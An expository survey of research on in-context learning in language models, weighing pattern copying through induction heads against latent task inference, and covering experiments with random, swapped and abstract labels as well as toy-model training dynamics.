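The vote is 88% for "positive". A third example, "Badly acted and far too long: negative", might score 1 because it also concerns acting, and "positive" would then fall to 67%. The number of examples matters as well as their similarity. If the prompt had eight unrelated negative reviews instead of one, they would narrowly outvote the single similar one, by 8 to 7.4. If the first review had the wrong label, the vote would favor that label. Researchers have found "false induction heads" that similarly copy wrong labels.

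The new review shares no words with "A joy from start to finish", so the head must be comparing meanings that earlier layers extracted. It also has to compare the right aspect of the meaning. If the labels were "comedy" and "drama", the same reviews would have to be compared differently, and using the examples to choose how to compare them looks a lot like inferring the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a possible case of this. It reports separate "context matching" heads, whose activity indicates which of several hidden sets of rules a sequence is following. When these heads were inactive, induction heads were worse at attending to the right earlier token.

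In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) start from assumptions like those of Xie and colleagues and prove that the Bayesian answer approaches a similarity-weighted vote as the number of examples grows, apart from an error that depends on how far the task differs from pretraining text as a whole. They also argue that a model would use the vote because computing the Bayesian answer directly takes a chain of calculations that grows with every example, while a model has a fixed number of layers. The vote needs only one attention layer, once earlier layers have encoded the meaning of each example.

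Han and colleagues then looked for such a vote in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, using a standard set of film reviews. For each of the model's 448 attention heads, they used the head's attention to the examples as voting weights and compared the outcome with the model's answer. The best head's vote agreed with the model 89% of the time. Much of this agreement would be expected anyway, because the model was right about 90% of the time and the head's vote 86%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the two would have agreed on about 79% of the reviews. The extra agreement is some evidence that the model uses a vote, though it may also arise because some reviews are hard for any method. Han and colleagues say that their account doesn't explain why the order of examples matters or why models can tolerate random labels.

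Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave models as many as 3,000 demonstrations. Increasing the number from 10 to 1,000 raised the accuracy of one version of Llama 2 by an average of 37 points across five classification tasks. They suspected that the model was looking up relevant examples rather than building a general rule from all of them. They let each demonstration attend only to others nearby, while the final question could still attend to all of them. Accuracy stayed nearly the same, so the model did not need to combine distant demonstrations before processing the question.

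But their results don't fit a pure vote either. Grouping 1,169 demonstrations by label cut accuracy on one task by 26 points, although it changed none of the examples or labels. Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a demonstration is more useful when the model processes it near others with different labels. The model may need these contrasts to infer what distinguishes the labels.

### Learning a rule or its regularities

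If models rely on resemblance, they should do worse as new questions become less like the examples. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested this with nine tasks from computer science, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, whether "abcabb" occurs in a longer string, or whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. Programs generated the data with as little ordinary language as possible, so that the models had to learn from the prompt instead of using what they already knew. De Wynter gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE between 0 and 100 examples and collected 1.89 million predictions from each. He deliberately made 5% of the labels wrong, so a model that had learned the rule could score at most 95%.

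Accuracy generally rose with more examples, and de Wynter reports that the average peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than a typical few-shot prompt contains. The best average across models was 94% for finding "abcabb" but only 63% for solving mazes, although the two tasks are formally similar. This gap suggests that the models had no general method for learning rules from examples.

De Wynter also replaced the instructions with random words. With few examples, accuracy was poor and sometimes zero, but with many it nearly matched the accuracy of prompts with proper instructions. De Wynter concludes that models rely on statistical regularities in the examples. But latent task inference predicts the same result, because an instruction is one piece of evidence about the task and a hundred examples will outweigh it, as de Wynter's derivation from Bayes' rule shows.

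De Wynter's test of how accuracy changes as problems become less like the examples is more relevant to the dispute. Each task had five test sets, one drawn from the same distribution as the examples and four increasingly different, for instance with mazes of another size. Accuracy fell as the difference grew, and it fell fastest when the prompt asked the model to write out its reasoning in steps. This is what we would expect if the model matched surface features, since a model that had inferred the correct rule should have kept applying it. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning but is not a robust form of it.

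But the average effect was small. The fitted slope was −0.6, or −1.4 for prompts with written-out reasoning. The spread of the scores suggests that these are percentage points per step from one test set to the next, which would make the total falls about 2.5 and 5.5 points. Some of the fall could be because the altered questions were harder, even for a model that knew the rule.

Resemblance also has difficulty explaining the results on the zeros-and-ones task. Changing a single digit always changes the answer, so the strings most similar to a new one have the opposite label. A vote based on shared digits should do badly, yet GPT-4o reached 90%. The prompts that worked best on this task also had instructions, which may have let the model apply a rule it already knew. Either way, it did more than copy the label of the nearest string. The four models tested are from 2023 and 2024, and de Wynter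 expects newer reasoning models to score higher but to have the same weakness when the test data change.

### Answers that appear nowhere in the prompt

The main objection to the pattern-copying view is still the capital-city prompt, where the model answers "Nairobi" even though the word does not appear in the prompt. But if the ability to give such answers developed from literal copying, a model that never learned to copy well should lack it.

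In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model but left a token out of the training signal wherever an induction head could have predicted it from an earlier matching pair. This removed 32% of the tokens. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and it was 66% less accurate at continuing repeated random sequences than a model trained normally. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying.

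Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks like the capital-city one, with five examples each. The normal model averaged 20.6% and the one with suppressed copying 19.5%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appeared among the examples by chance. When the researchers prevented this, the normal model fell to 15.1% while the other rose to 22.1%. Part of the normal model's success had come from copying answers out of the prompt, and copying probably lowered its score when the right answer wasn't there. The scores are low, the models are small, and the main comparison uses one training run of each. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that strong literal copying is necessary for this kind of in-context learning.

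Supporters of the copying view can reply that models copy concepts as well as tokens. Olsson and colleagues found an induction head that helps with translation. Their prompt gave the same sentence about a temple in English, French and German. In the later versions, the head attended to the word in an earlier language whose meaning came next. The head by itself only partly raised the probability of the right translation, and they guess that later layers process its output further. If so, the head copies the meaning of "temple", and later layers turn it into "Tempel". Other researchers have since identified concept-level induction heads that seem to work this way. Şahin and colleagues found that such heads still developed when they suppressed token copying, so their experiment does not rule out the view that models copy concepts.

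The reply works better for translation than for capitals. The prompt already contains the meaning of "Tempel", in English and French, but it contains nothing about Nairobi, so the model would have to copy the relation between a country and its capital. If this is copying rather than inferring the task, the answer should depend mainly on the examples most similar to the question.

*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested this on many kinds of task by removing either the 10% of demonstrations most similar to the question or the 10% least similar. In classification tasks, removing the most similar ones did more harm, as we would expect if the model took a vote among the demonstrations. In most other tasks, the choice made little difference. Copying from similar examples therefore looks like a good explanation of how models classify new items, but a weaker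 one of how they do other tasks.

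## The view that models do both, depending on training and prompt

Copying and task inference each explain some experiments well and others badly. A third view is that a model can use several strategies, and which one it uses depends on its training data, its size and the prompt. The best evidence for this comes from very small models that researchers train from scratch on artificial tasks. For these tasks, researchers can calculate the ideal answer to every prompt under each strategy, then check which strategy's answers the model's match.

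### Memorised tasks and new ones

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt gives up to 16 examples, each pairing an input x (also eight numbers) with an output y, which is w·x plus random noise. The model must predict the output for the next input.

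Before training, the researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random, and the model then saw only those. It could do well in two ways. One was to memorise the training tasks, see which of them fit the examples, and average them with weights

weight of task i ∝ exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other way was to ignore the training tasks and estimate w directly from the examples by ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

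estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the inputs of the examples, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix.

An example with a single number, w, shows the difference between the memorising strategy and ridge regression. Suppose that training contained only w = 1 and w = 4, and that σ² is 0.25. The prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, so the true w is 2, and the correct output for 3 is 6. The squared errors total 5 for w = 1 and 20 for w = 4, so the memorising strategy puts nearly all the weight on w = 1 and gives 3. Ridge regression estimates w as 1.9 and gives 5.7. If the true w had been 1, the memorising strategy would have been almost exactly right and ridge regression slightly off.

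The models trained on up to about 64 tasks matched the memorising strategy and did poorly on new tasks. Those trained on more tasks came closer to ridge regression, and with 32,768 tasks they did as well as ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two training tasks.

Memorising the training tasks gives the lowest possible training error, so further training on the same tasks should favour it. It did so only below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above the threshold, further training made the models more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training error. Raventós and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised a blurred version of the tasks. They replaced each task in the memorising strategy with a cloud of similar tasks, choosing the best size for the cloud, and the models still did better than this strategy on new tasks.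 When they lengthened w from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold only about doubled each time, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

They call the behaviour above the threshold "non-Bayesian", but this depends on the choice of prior, because both strategies follow Bayes' rule. The memorising strategy has a prior spread evenly over the training tasks, while ridge regression has a bell-shaped prior over all possible tasks. The result counts against the simplest form of latent task inference, in which the model only picks out a task from pretraining, but not against the broader idea of inference. It also makes a model's ability to handle something like Yang and colleagues' invented word endings less puzzling.

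### Copying as a way to carry out an inference

Neither strategy in the regression experiment looks much like copying, because the right number is almost never in the prompt. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, chose a setting where copying can help. They trained two-layer models on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. Every sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the model had to work out the chain from the sequence itself. With k possible tokens, the ideal estimate of the probability that token j follows token i is

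(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where Nᵢ is the number of earlier times that something followed i, and cᵢⱼ is the number of times it was j. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and A has appeared seven times with B after it on four of them. The ideal probability of B after the next A is (4 + 1) / (7 + 3), or 50%.

An induction head can compute nearly the same thing. If it attends equally to the seven tokens that followed an earlier A, it gives B a probability of 57%, because four of them are B. The small difference comes from the prior, which contributes the 1 and the k, and the difference shrinks as the sequence gets longer. Edelman and colleagues proved that two attention layers are enough for this calculation. The models they trained formed induction heads of this kind, and their predictions were close to ideal. During training, the models first gave every token the same probability, then used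 how often each token had appeared overall, and then switched abruptly to counting pairs.

This model infers and copies at once, because it computes a good estimate of a hidden chain (inference) by looking up earlier occurrences of the current token and pooling what came next (copying). Han and colleagues showed that the two also overlap for labelled examples, by proving that the Bayesian answer approaches a similarity-weighted vote. Evidence that a model uses induction heads is therefore not, by itself, evidence against inference.

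*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data, so a model could not memorise the chains. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) made memorisation possible by drawing all the training sequences from a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains. A model could then either retrieve the training chains that best fit the sequence or estimate the chain from the sequence alone, using single-token frequencies or pairs in either case. Two tests distinguish these four strategies. The first shuffles the sequence, which destroys the information in pairs but leaves the frequencies unchanged, to show whether the model uses pairs. The second compares the model's predictions for an unfamiliar chain with the training chains and with a new random set of the same size. If the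 model is retrieving, its predictions will be closer to the training chains.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, then traced the circuits behind these strategies by disabling one connection at a time in a two-layer model. The model used an induction head to estimate a chain from pairs in the sequence, but a different circuit to retrieve a memorised chain from pairs. In the retrieval circuit, the first layer encoded the pairs, and the second layer's attention pooled them over the whole sequence into a task vector, an internal summary of which chain produced the sequence. The last feed-forward block turned this summary into stored probabilities.

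In these models, the copying circuit can handle new chains, but the circuit that identifies a hidden task can't. People who describe copying as shallow and inference as deep would probably have expected the opposite. This division may not hold in every model, since Gibson and colleagues showed in a simplified model that the summarising circuit can also handle new chains under some architectures.

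Some claims on the two sides still conflict, such as those about matters the prompt doesn't cover. Suppose that a chain has ten possible tokens and A appears for the first time at the end of the sequence. A model that only counts has not seen any token follow A, so the formula gives every token (0 + 1) / (0 + 10), or 10%. A model that has recognised the chain from its other tokens can use what it memorised about A. This is a simpler version of the prompt about the man with a dog called Blondi.

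The other disagreement is over whether the model draws a single conclusion from the examples. If it does, it should hardly need the examples once it has formed a summary of them, and transferring that summary to another prompt should transfer the behaviour too. If it looks up passages instead, it needs the examples every time. Distinguishing what is computed from how it is computed doesn't resolve either disagreement, because the two accounts predict different results in both cases.

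### What decides which strategy wins

Park and colleagues found that models trained on few chains retrieved them, while models trained on many estimated new ones. Models trained on an intermediate number started out retrieving, switched to estimating, and then slowly returned to retrieving as training continued. Changing only the length of the prompt could also change which strategy dominated. One likely reason is that recognising a familiar chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating a new one.

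Models also mix the strategies. A weighted average of the four reproduced the models' predictions almost perfectly. Weights fitted only to sequences from the training chains also predicted how well a model would do on new chains, including when it would get worse. Larger models were more likely to memorise. A model four times as wide needed 16 times as many training chains before it would estimate new chains from pairs, presumably because it had more room to store the training chains.

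Since memorising gives a lower training error, it is odd that models learn a general strategy at all, and odder that they learn it first. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this as a trade-off between fit and complexity. They treat training itself as Bayesian updating, with the two strategies as the hypotheses:

log-odds of memorising = γN¹⁻ᵅ ΔL − ΔK

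N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's error is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex that strategy is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate a strategy's complexity by how small ordinary compression software can make its code and data, then raise that estimate to a power β. Early in training, N is small, so the difference in complexity matters more and the model uses the simpler, general strategy. As N grows, the memorising strategy's lower error eventually outweighs its complexity, and the model switches to it. Training on more tasks delays the switch, because the memorising strategy has to store them all and so becomes more complex.

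They tested the formula on linear regression, a classification task, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn, fitting only α, β and γ for each. The formula's predictions explained 97% of the variance in the models' answers on regression, with an average agreement of 0.92 on classification and a rank correlation of 0.97 on the urns. The formula also correctly predicted that the time before a model switches to memorising grows faster than the number of tasks, although the models trained longest switched somewhat later than predicted. The fitted penalty for complexity was smaller in larger models, which fits Park and colleagues' result on width.

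This is a very good fit for three constants, but it is a little less impressive than it sounds because Wurgaft and colleagues could calculate both strategies exactly, and one or the other already matched the models well under most conditions. The formula only had to give the mixture of the two. They fitted it to sequences from the training tasks and left new tasks for later work. The mixture depends only on training, not on the prompt, so the formula can't explain why a longer prompt would bring out a different strategy.

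It is also unclear whether diverse training keeps a model general permanently. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues reported. Gibson and colleagues found signs of a second, higher threshold, above which the network can't reliably store the chains and never goes back to memorising them. Mathematical models reproduce parts of this pattern. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a model in which the data needed to learn the general solution doesn't depend on the number of topics in the training documents. With enough topics, the model therefore learns the general solution first and later replaces it with a specialised one. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) presents a model whose error on test data rises during training with 10 tasks but keeps falling with 100.

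In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that competing strategies can also help each other. Their two-layer models saw two labelled handwritten characters and had to label a third character of the same type as one of them. Each of the 12,800 types kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either use the labels in the prompt or remember them. To see which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training the models followed the prompt, and later they gave the label they had memorised. Even then, they could hardly do the task unless the correct label appeared in the prompt. The models ended up with a hybrid strategy, using memory to choose between the labels in the prompt.

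The two strategies shared the second layer, whose heads copy a label from the prompt. Only the first layer changed, from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, which behaved as before. When they reshuffled the labels for every prompt, so that memorising was useless, a new model was very slow to learn to follow the prompt. It learned quickly when given the second layer of a fully trained model, so the strategy that eventually displaced prompt-following had also helped it to appear.

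Singh and colleagues also changed which strategy the model ended up using. In the original data, the prompt and the question usually showed different drawings of the matching character. When they made the two drawings identical, prompt-following became as reliable as memory and no longer faded. The same change worked in a 12-layer model, where prompt-following had originally faded much more slowly.

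### From small models to full-scale ones

*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models trained on ordinary text do more with examples than recall memorised passages. Niu and colleagues tested Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and several Llama 3 models, on patterns of random tokens that could not have been in the training data. Pythia models with 410 million parameters or more continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93–100% of the time, which rules out pure memorisation.

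But the models were less accurate when the sequence contained rarer tokens. Across token ranges, accuracy correlated at about −0.7 with a rough measure of rarity. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tokens stopped closing fairly early in training and was about the same in models of all sizes. Accuracy also depended on details that shouldn't affect an exact procedure. In one task, each example listed four random words and then repeated the word in a fixed position. The 12-billion-parameter model got 90% right when this was the last word and 22% when it was the second. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm that works on any input.

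The first half of this conclusion is safer than the second. A network could have a general copying procedure and still fail on rare tokens because it represents them poorly. The effect of difficulty may also be less permanent than Niu and colleagues suggest. When they inserted ten random tokens into the repeated pattern and changed those tokens in the second occurrence, the largest Pythia model got 71% right, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is smaller but was trained on far more text, got 94%.

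These results fit the idea of a mixture, but they don't show strategies competing. The best evidence of competition in large models comes from Wen and colleagues, who followed OLMo 3, an open model, through its pretraining. On the test with sums whose answers count upwards, the 32-billion-parameter version did the arithmetic correctly 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests were steady throughout. A single further training step hardly changed its answers, so the swings were not step-to-step noise. Averaging five versions of the model reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that recent training data affects which kind prevails. They also report that choosing the data deliberately can make the behaviour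 more stable.

This broadly fits the third position, but the theory from small models doesn't predict the details. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the log-odds of memorising only rise with training, so a model can switch at most once, but OLMo 3 switched repeatedly. Larger toy models also memorised more, whereas the larger OLMo 3 did the task more often. These findings may be compatible. The toy models memorised whole tasks, but web text probably contains far too many tasks for any model to store, and the smaller OLMo 3 instead fell back on simple patterns such as counting. As Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to count the tasks in web text, so we can't tell which side of a diversity threshold a real model is on.

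A large model's strategy can also differ from one question to the next. From about 2 trillion training tokens onwards, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 could name Hitler from harmless biographical facts around 90% of the time, but its accuracy on further questions about him varied between 20% and 95% from one saved version to the next. A model can apparently recognise a persona reliably and still not answer consistently as that persona. Within each type of test, performance on one dataset was usually only weakly related to performance on another, though more strongly in larger models. An experiment showing that a model copies on one task is therefore weak evidence about what it does on another.

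## Whether correct labels in the examples matter

The oldest way to compare the two explanations is to change the answers in the examples and see how the model responds. In the earlier film-review prompt, the model must label "Warm, funny and beautifully acted", and the most similar review has the label "positive". An experimenter can assign the example labels at random, swap them, or replace them with meaningless words, like "foo" for good reviews and "bar" for bad ones. The two explanations predict the following answers for the last review.

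| Labels in the prompt | The model only recognises a familiar task | The model infers or learns the mapping shown | The model copies the label of the most similar review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | "positive" | "positive", but less surely as random labels pile up | "positive" or "negative", by chance |
| Swapped | "positive" | "negative", once the examples outweigh its prior | "negative" |
| Meaningless | "foo" or "bar", by chance | "foo" | "foo" |

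Inferring the task and copying the pattern would lead to different answers only when the labels in the examples are random. In that case, the accuracy of a model that only copied would fall to chance after the first few examples.

### Random labels

Min and colleagues tested random labels on six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. They used each model in two ways. The direct method picks the label that is most likely given the input, and the channel method picks the label that makes the input most likely. Each prompt held 16 examples. The 26 datasets included sentiment, hate speech and multiple-choice questions, but they tested the two largest models on only six of them. Random labels lowered the scores of nearly all the models by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

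Other parts of the examples mattered more than whether the labels were correct. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. With the direct method, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points. Giving the texts without labels, or the labels without texts, was about as bad as giving no examples. Min and colleagues conclude that if learning a task means picking up the link between inputs and labels, the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt. The models may have relied on what they learned in pretraining instead of the task shown.

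Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, argued that averaging over datasets had hidden some large effects. They tested GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion, on 17 classification datasets. They varied the percentage s of examples with correct labels and fitted a straight line:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ is the number of points of accuracy lost for each percentage point of labels made wrong. It was about 0.31 overall, so accuracy would be about 31 points lower with all labels wrong than with all labels correct. The slope was 0.815 for one hate-speech dataset and slightly negative for some tasks. On most tasks with slopes below 0.1, the models did little better than guessing, so they had little accuracy to lose.

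In a two-label task, random labels leave about half the examples correct, so this line implies a loss of roughly 15 points, far more than Min and colleagues found. They point out that such estimates interpolate from wrong labels, whereas they drew random labels directly. The difference could matter because consistently wrong labels, unlike random ones, point to an opposite rule. The choice of method also explains some of the disagreement. Yoo and colleagues found that models were less sensitive to wrong labels with the channel method and when the prompt described the task in more detail.

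Measuring accuracy can miss a loss of confidence, because a model is still right if random labels lower the probability of the right answer from 95% to 60%. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore measured the probability that LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models gave to the correct label on nine tasks. When a model given correct labels did better than chance, random labels almost always made it perform worse. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on film reviews, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the correct label by 0.51, so the correct label was typically about 1.7 times as probable when the examples were labelled correctly.

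Random labels did more damage as the number of examples grew, which may be why Min and colleagues saw little damage with 16. This is roughly what we would expect if the model infers the task, since more random labels are stronger evidence that the labels are random. It is harder to explain by copying alone, which should have done most of its damage with the first few examples.

### Swapped and meaningless labels

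In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues swapped a growing share of the labels in six two-label tasks, with 16 examples of each label. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that fully followed the swap would get close to 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels swapped to 22.5% with all swapped, and Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Smaller models hardly changed their answers. Wei and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to override what they learned in pretraining as they get larger.

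The evidence that swapped labels affect larger models more is not clear-cut. With swapped labels, the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fell only to the level of guessing, so Wei and colleagues counted it as a "small" model. They also didn't know the size of text-davinci-002, which may have differed from GPT-3 in other ways. The comparison within the PaLM family is better, because its three models were trained on the same data. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, a 2024 follow-up, also found that swapped labels affected larger models more, with and without instruction tuning.

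Instruction tuning is post-training on tasks phrased as instructions. When all the labels in the examples were swapped, the tuned version of PaLM never scored below chance against the original labels, so it did not follow the swap. Yet at 8 billion parameters it beat the untuned version by 9.6 points when the labels were "foo" and "bar". The tuning seems to have made the model better at learning new mappings while making it rely more on the usual meanings of words. In terms of latent task inference, it raised the prior for the ordinary task. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow swaps, even though that training included no swapped labels.

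Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities that ordinary tests combine. In task recognition, the model identifies a task it already knows from the inputs and the labels, without using the information about which label goes with which input:

P(answer | question, input–label pairs) = P(answer | question, inputs, labels)

In task learning, the model learns a new mapping from the example pairs. Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning by comparing correct labels with random labels, which allow only recognition, and with abstract labels such as numbers or letters, which require learning. They reassigned the abstract labels for every prompt because the models tended to associate even "0" with "negative". They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets.

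With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of model size or the number of examples. The smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by around 10 points with eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with larger models and more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did about as well as with correct labels. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

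The largest GPT-3 model could therefore learn arbitrary labels in this experiment, though it failed to follow swapped ones in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. It probably failed because the familiar meanings of the labels interfered, not because it was generally unable to learn a mapping from the prompt.

The distinction between recognition and learning is useful, but it is different from the one between inference and copying. A model can handle abstract labels either by copying the label of a similar example or by inferring a task such as "sort by sentiment and use these symbols". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning may be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps patterns in the prompt to concepts from pretraining. There is some evidence that recognition and learning are at least partly separate. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context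 Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that they compete during pretraining. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) links them to different attention heads.

Kossen and colleagues wanted to test a mapping from inputs to labels that models couldn't already know, so they used private messages between two of themselves and asked models which of the two had written each one. The models might have known what identifying an author involves, but they couldn't have known how these two people write. All but one of the models did better than guessing. Recognizing a familiar task can't explain this by itself, though matching each message to similar ones earlier in the prompt could.

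Kossen and colleagues also disagree with Wei and colleagues about swapped labels. In Kossen's experiments, smaller models changed their predictions too, and larger ones didn't fully overcome their pretraining. Several models reached well above 50% accuracy on the swapped labels, but their confidence levelled off lower than it did with the usual labels. Telling the models about the swap helped at first but eventually made no difference. The models learned arbitrary labels more slowly than the usual ones but faster than swapped ones.

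If the evidence from examples simply added up, as in the log-odds calculation, enough examples should overcome any prior. Kossen and colleagues interpret the levelling-off as a lasting effect of pretraining that examples can't remove. But their prompts already filled the models' context windows, so they couldn't test longer ones. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, used far more examples, including financial sentences with swapped sentiment labels, and found that many-shot prompts can overcome biases from pretraining. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports a test with the same set-up, in which the model learned the swap but needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. A low prior for "give the opposite label" would explain both results. The limit that Kossen and colleagues found may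 have come from the length of their prompts, though they also used different models.

Kossen and colleagues then changed the rule partway through the prompt. Some prompts started with correct labels and switched to swapped ones, some did the reverse, and others alternated. If a model weighed all the examples equally, their order should have made no difference once it had seen equal numbers of both. Instead, the models favoured whichever rule came last. Copying from recent matches would explain this, but so would inference if the model allows for the rule having changed.

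### Solving the task before choosing the word

Tao, Chen and Liu (2024), in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, proposed that a model given odd labels first solves the task, then puts the answer into the words the examples use. If so, the first stage should be the same whether the labels are "true" and "false" or "cat" and "dog".

Their main experiment used a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They ran the model on a prompt with the labels "true" and "false" and a question it answered "true", and saved its internal activations at the last token. They then ran it on a second prompt, in which "cat" stood for true and "dog" for false, with a different question that it answered "dog". During this second run, they replaced the last token's activation at one layer with the saved activation from the same layer. If the saved activation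 held the answer in a form the model had not yet converted into a label, the model should now answer "cat", even though "cat" was not a label in the first prompt and was the wrong answer to the second question.

In Gemma-7B, replacing the activation at any one of the first 17 layers rarely changed the answer to "cat" (or its equivalent). At layers 18 to 20, it did so at least 70% of the time for nearly all the pairs of labels that Tao and colleagues tried. From layer 21 onwards, the model increasingly answered "true", as though the answer was already in words by then. They found similar patterns in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and when the task was to judge the sentiment of film reviews, but the pattern was less clear for sorting news by topic.

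The saved activation might have carried only the first question, leaving the second run to solve it. To check this, Tao and colleagues used "true" and "false" in both prompts but made the first prompt demonstrate a different task, such as identifying the kind of text a sentence came from. The second prompt contained no information about that task. When they replaced the activation at similar layers, the second run still often gave the answer to the first prompt's task, so the first run must already have worked it out. These results varied more from task to task. Tao and colleagues also generally tested only cases where the model was more than 70% accurate, so their account explains how models succeed with odd labels better than why they sometimes fail.

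A two-stage process would help explain why random labels often do little harm. The first stage can rely on what the model learned in pretraining, even if the labels in the prompt are wrong. The second stage has to use the pairing of inputs with labels, because nothing else in the prompt indicates that "cat" means true. Tao and colleagues don't establish how the model finds the right word. It could recognise a known task in the first stage and copy a label in the second, which would fit the view that models both infer tasks and copy patterns.

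### Tests on newer models

Recent results on small models conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that none of eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters learned swapped labels coherently. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested could learn them, including some with about 1.3 billion parameters. Some of these models were Mamba networks, which have no attention heads and so can't rely on induction heads. The second paper measures how much accuracy improves when the prompt contains examples. A model that starts out giving the usual labels scores badly on swapped ones, so it can improve just by becoming less confident in the usual labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) describes a clearer failure. When "yes" and "no" were swapped in a task about whether a series of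 steps leads back to the start, examples alone worked very badly and fine-tuning worked much better.

Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, prompted six models of up to 8 billion parameters with short descriptions of animals, such as "barks, fetches sticks", each labeled "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labeled "cat", the models identified dogs correctly at most 12% of the time, compared with 51–86% when the labels were balanced. In a version with four animals, random labels lowered accuracy from 78–92% to 45–73%, a much larger drop than Min and colleagues found.

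Liu also used five nonsense words as labels, with no consistent meaning. The models gave these words 42–67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this contradicts Bayesian inference, because the nonsense words fit no known concept and the model should therefore give sensible answers instead. But a good reasoner who had seen eight answers, all from the same short list of nonsense words, would expect the next answer to come from that list too. The low figure for "dog" may also only mean that the nonsense labels failed to make it more likely, since in the version with four animals, the models gave the right animal 0.2% or less when the prompt had no examples.

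Another of Liu's results is harder to explain as inference. After seven misleading examples, one correct example placed just before the question raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example placed first had no effect. If the model were inferring the task, one example should rarely outweigh seven, even if the model allowed for a change of rule. Copying the most recent label that fits would produce this result.

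A larger model can also follow changed labels even when the prompt correctly defines them. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B sort political texts into categories. The prompt for each text included the most similar examples from a training set. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, they swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the examples but kept the correct written definitions. The larger model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.43. With the labels swapped and no definitions, it was 0.40, so the definitions helped very little. The drop was much smaller for sentences from party manifestos, from 0.57 to 0.54, but the swap affected only two of the 49 labels in that task.

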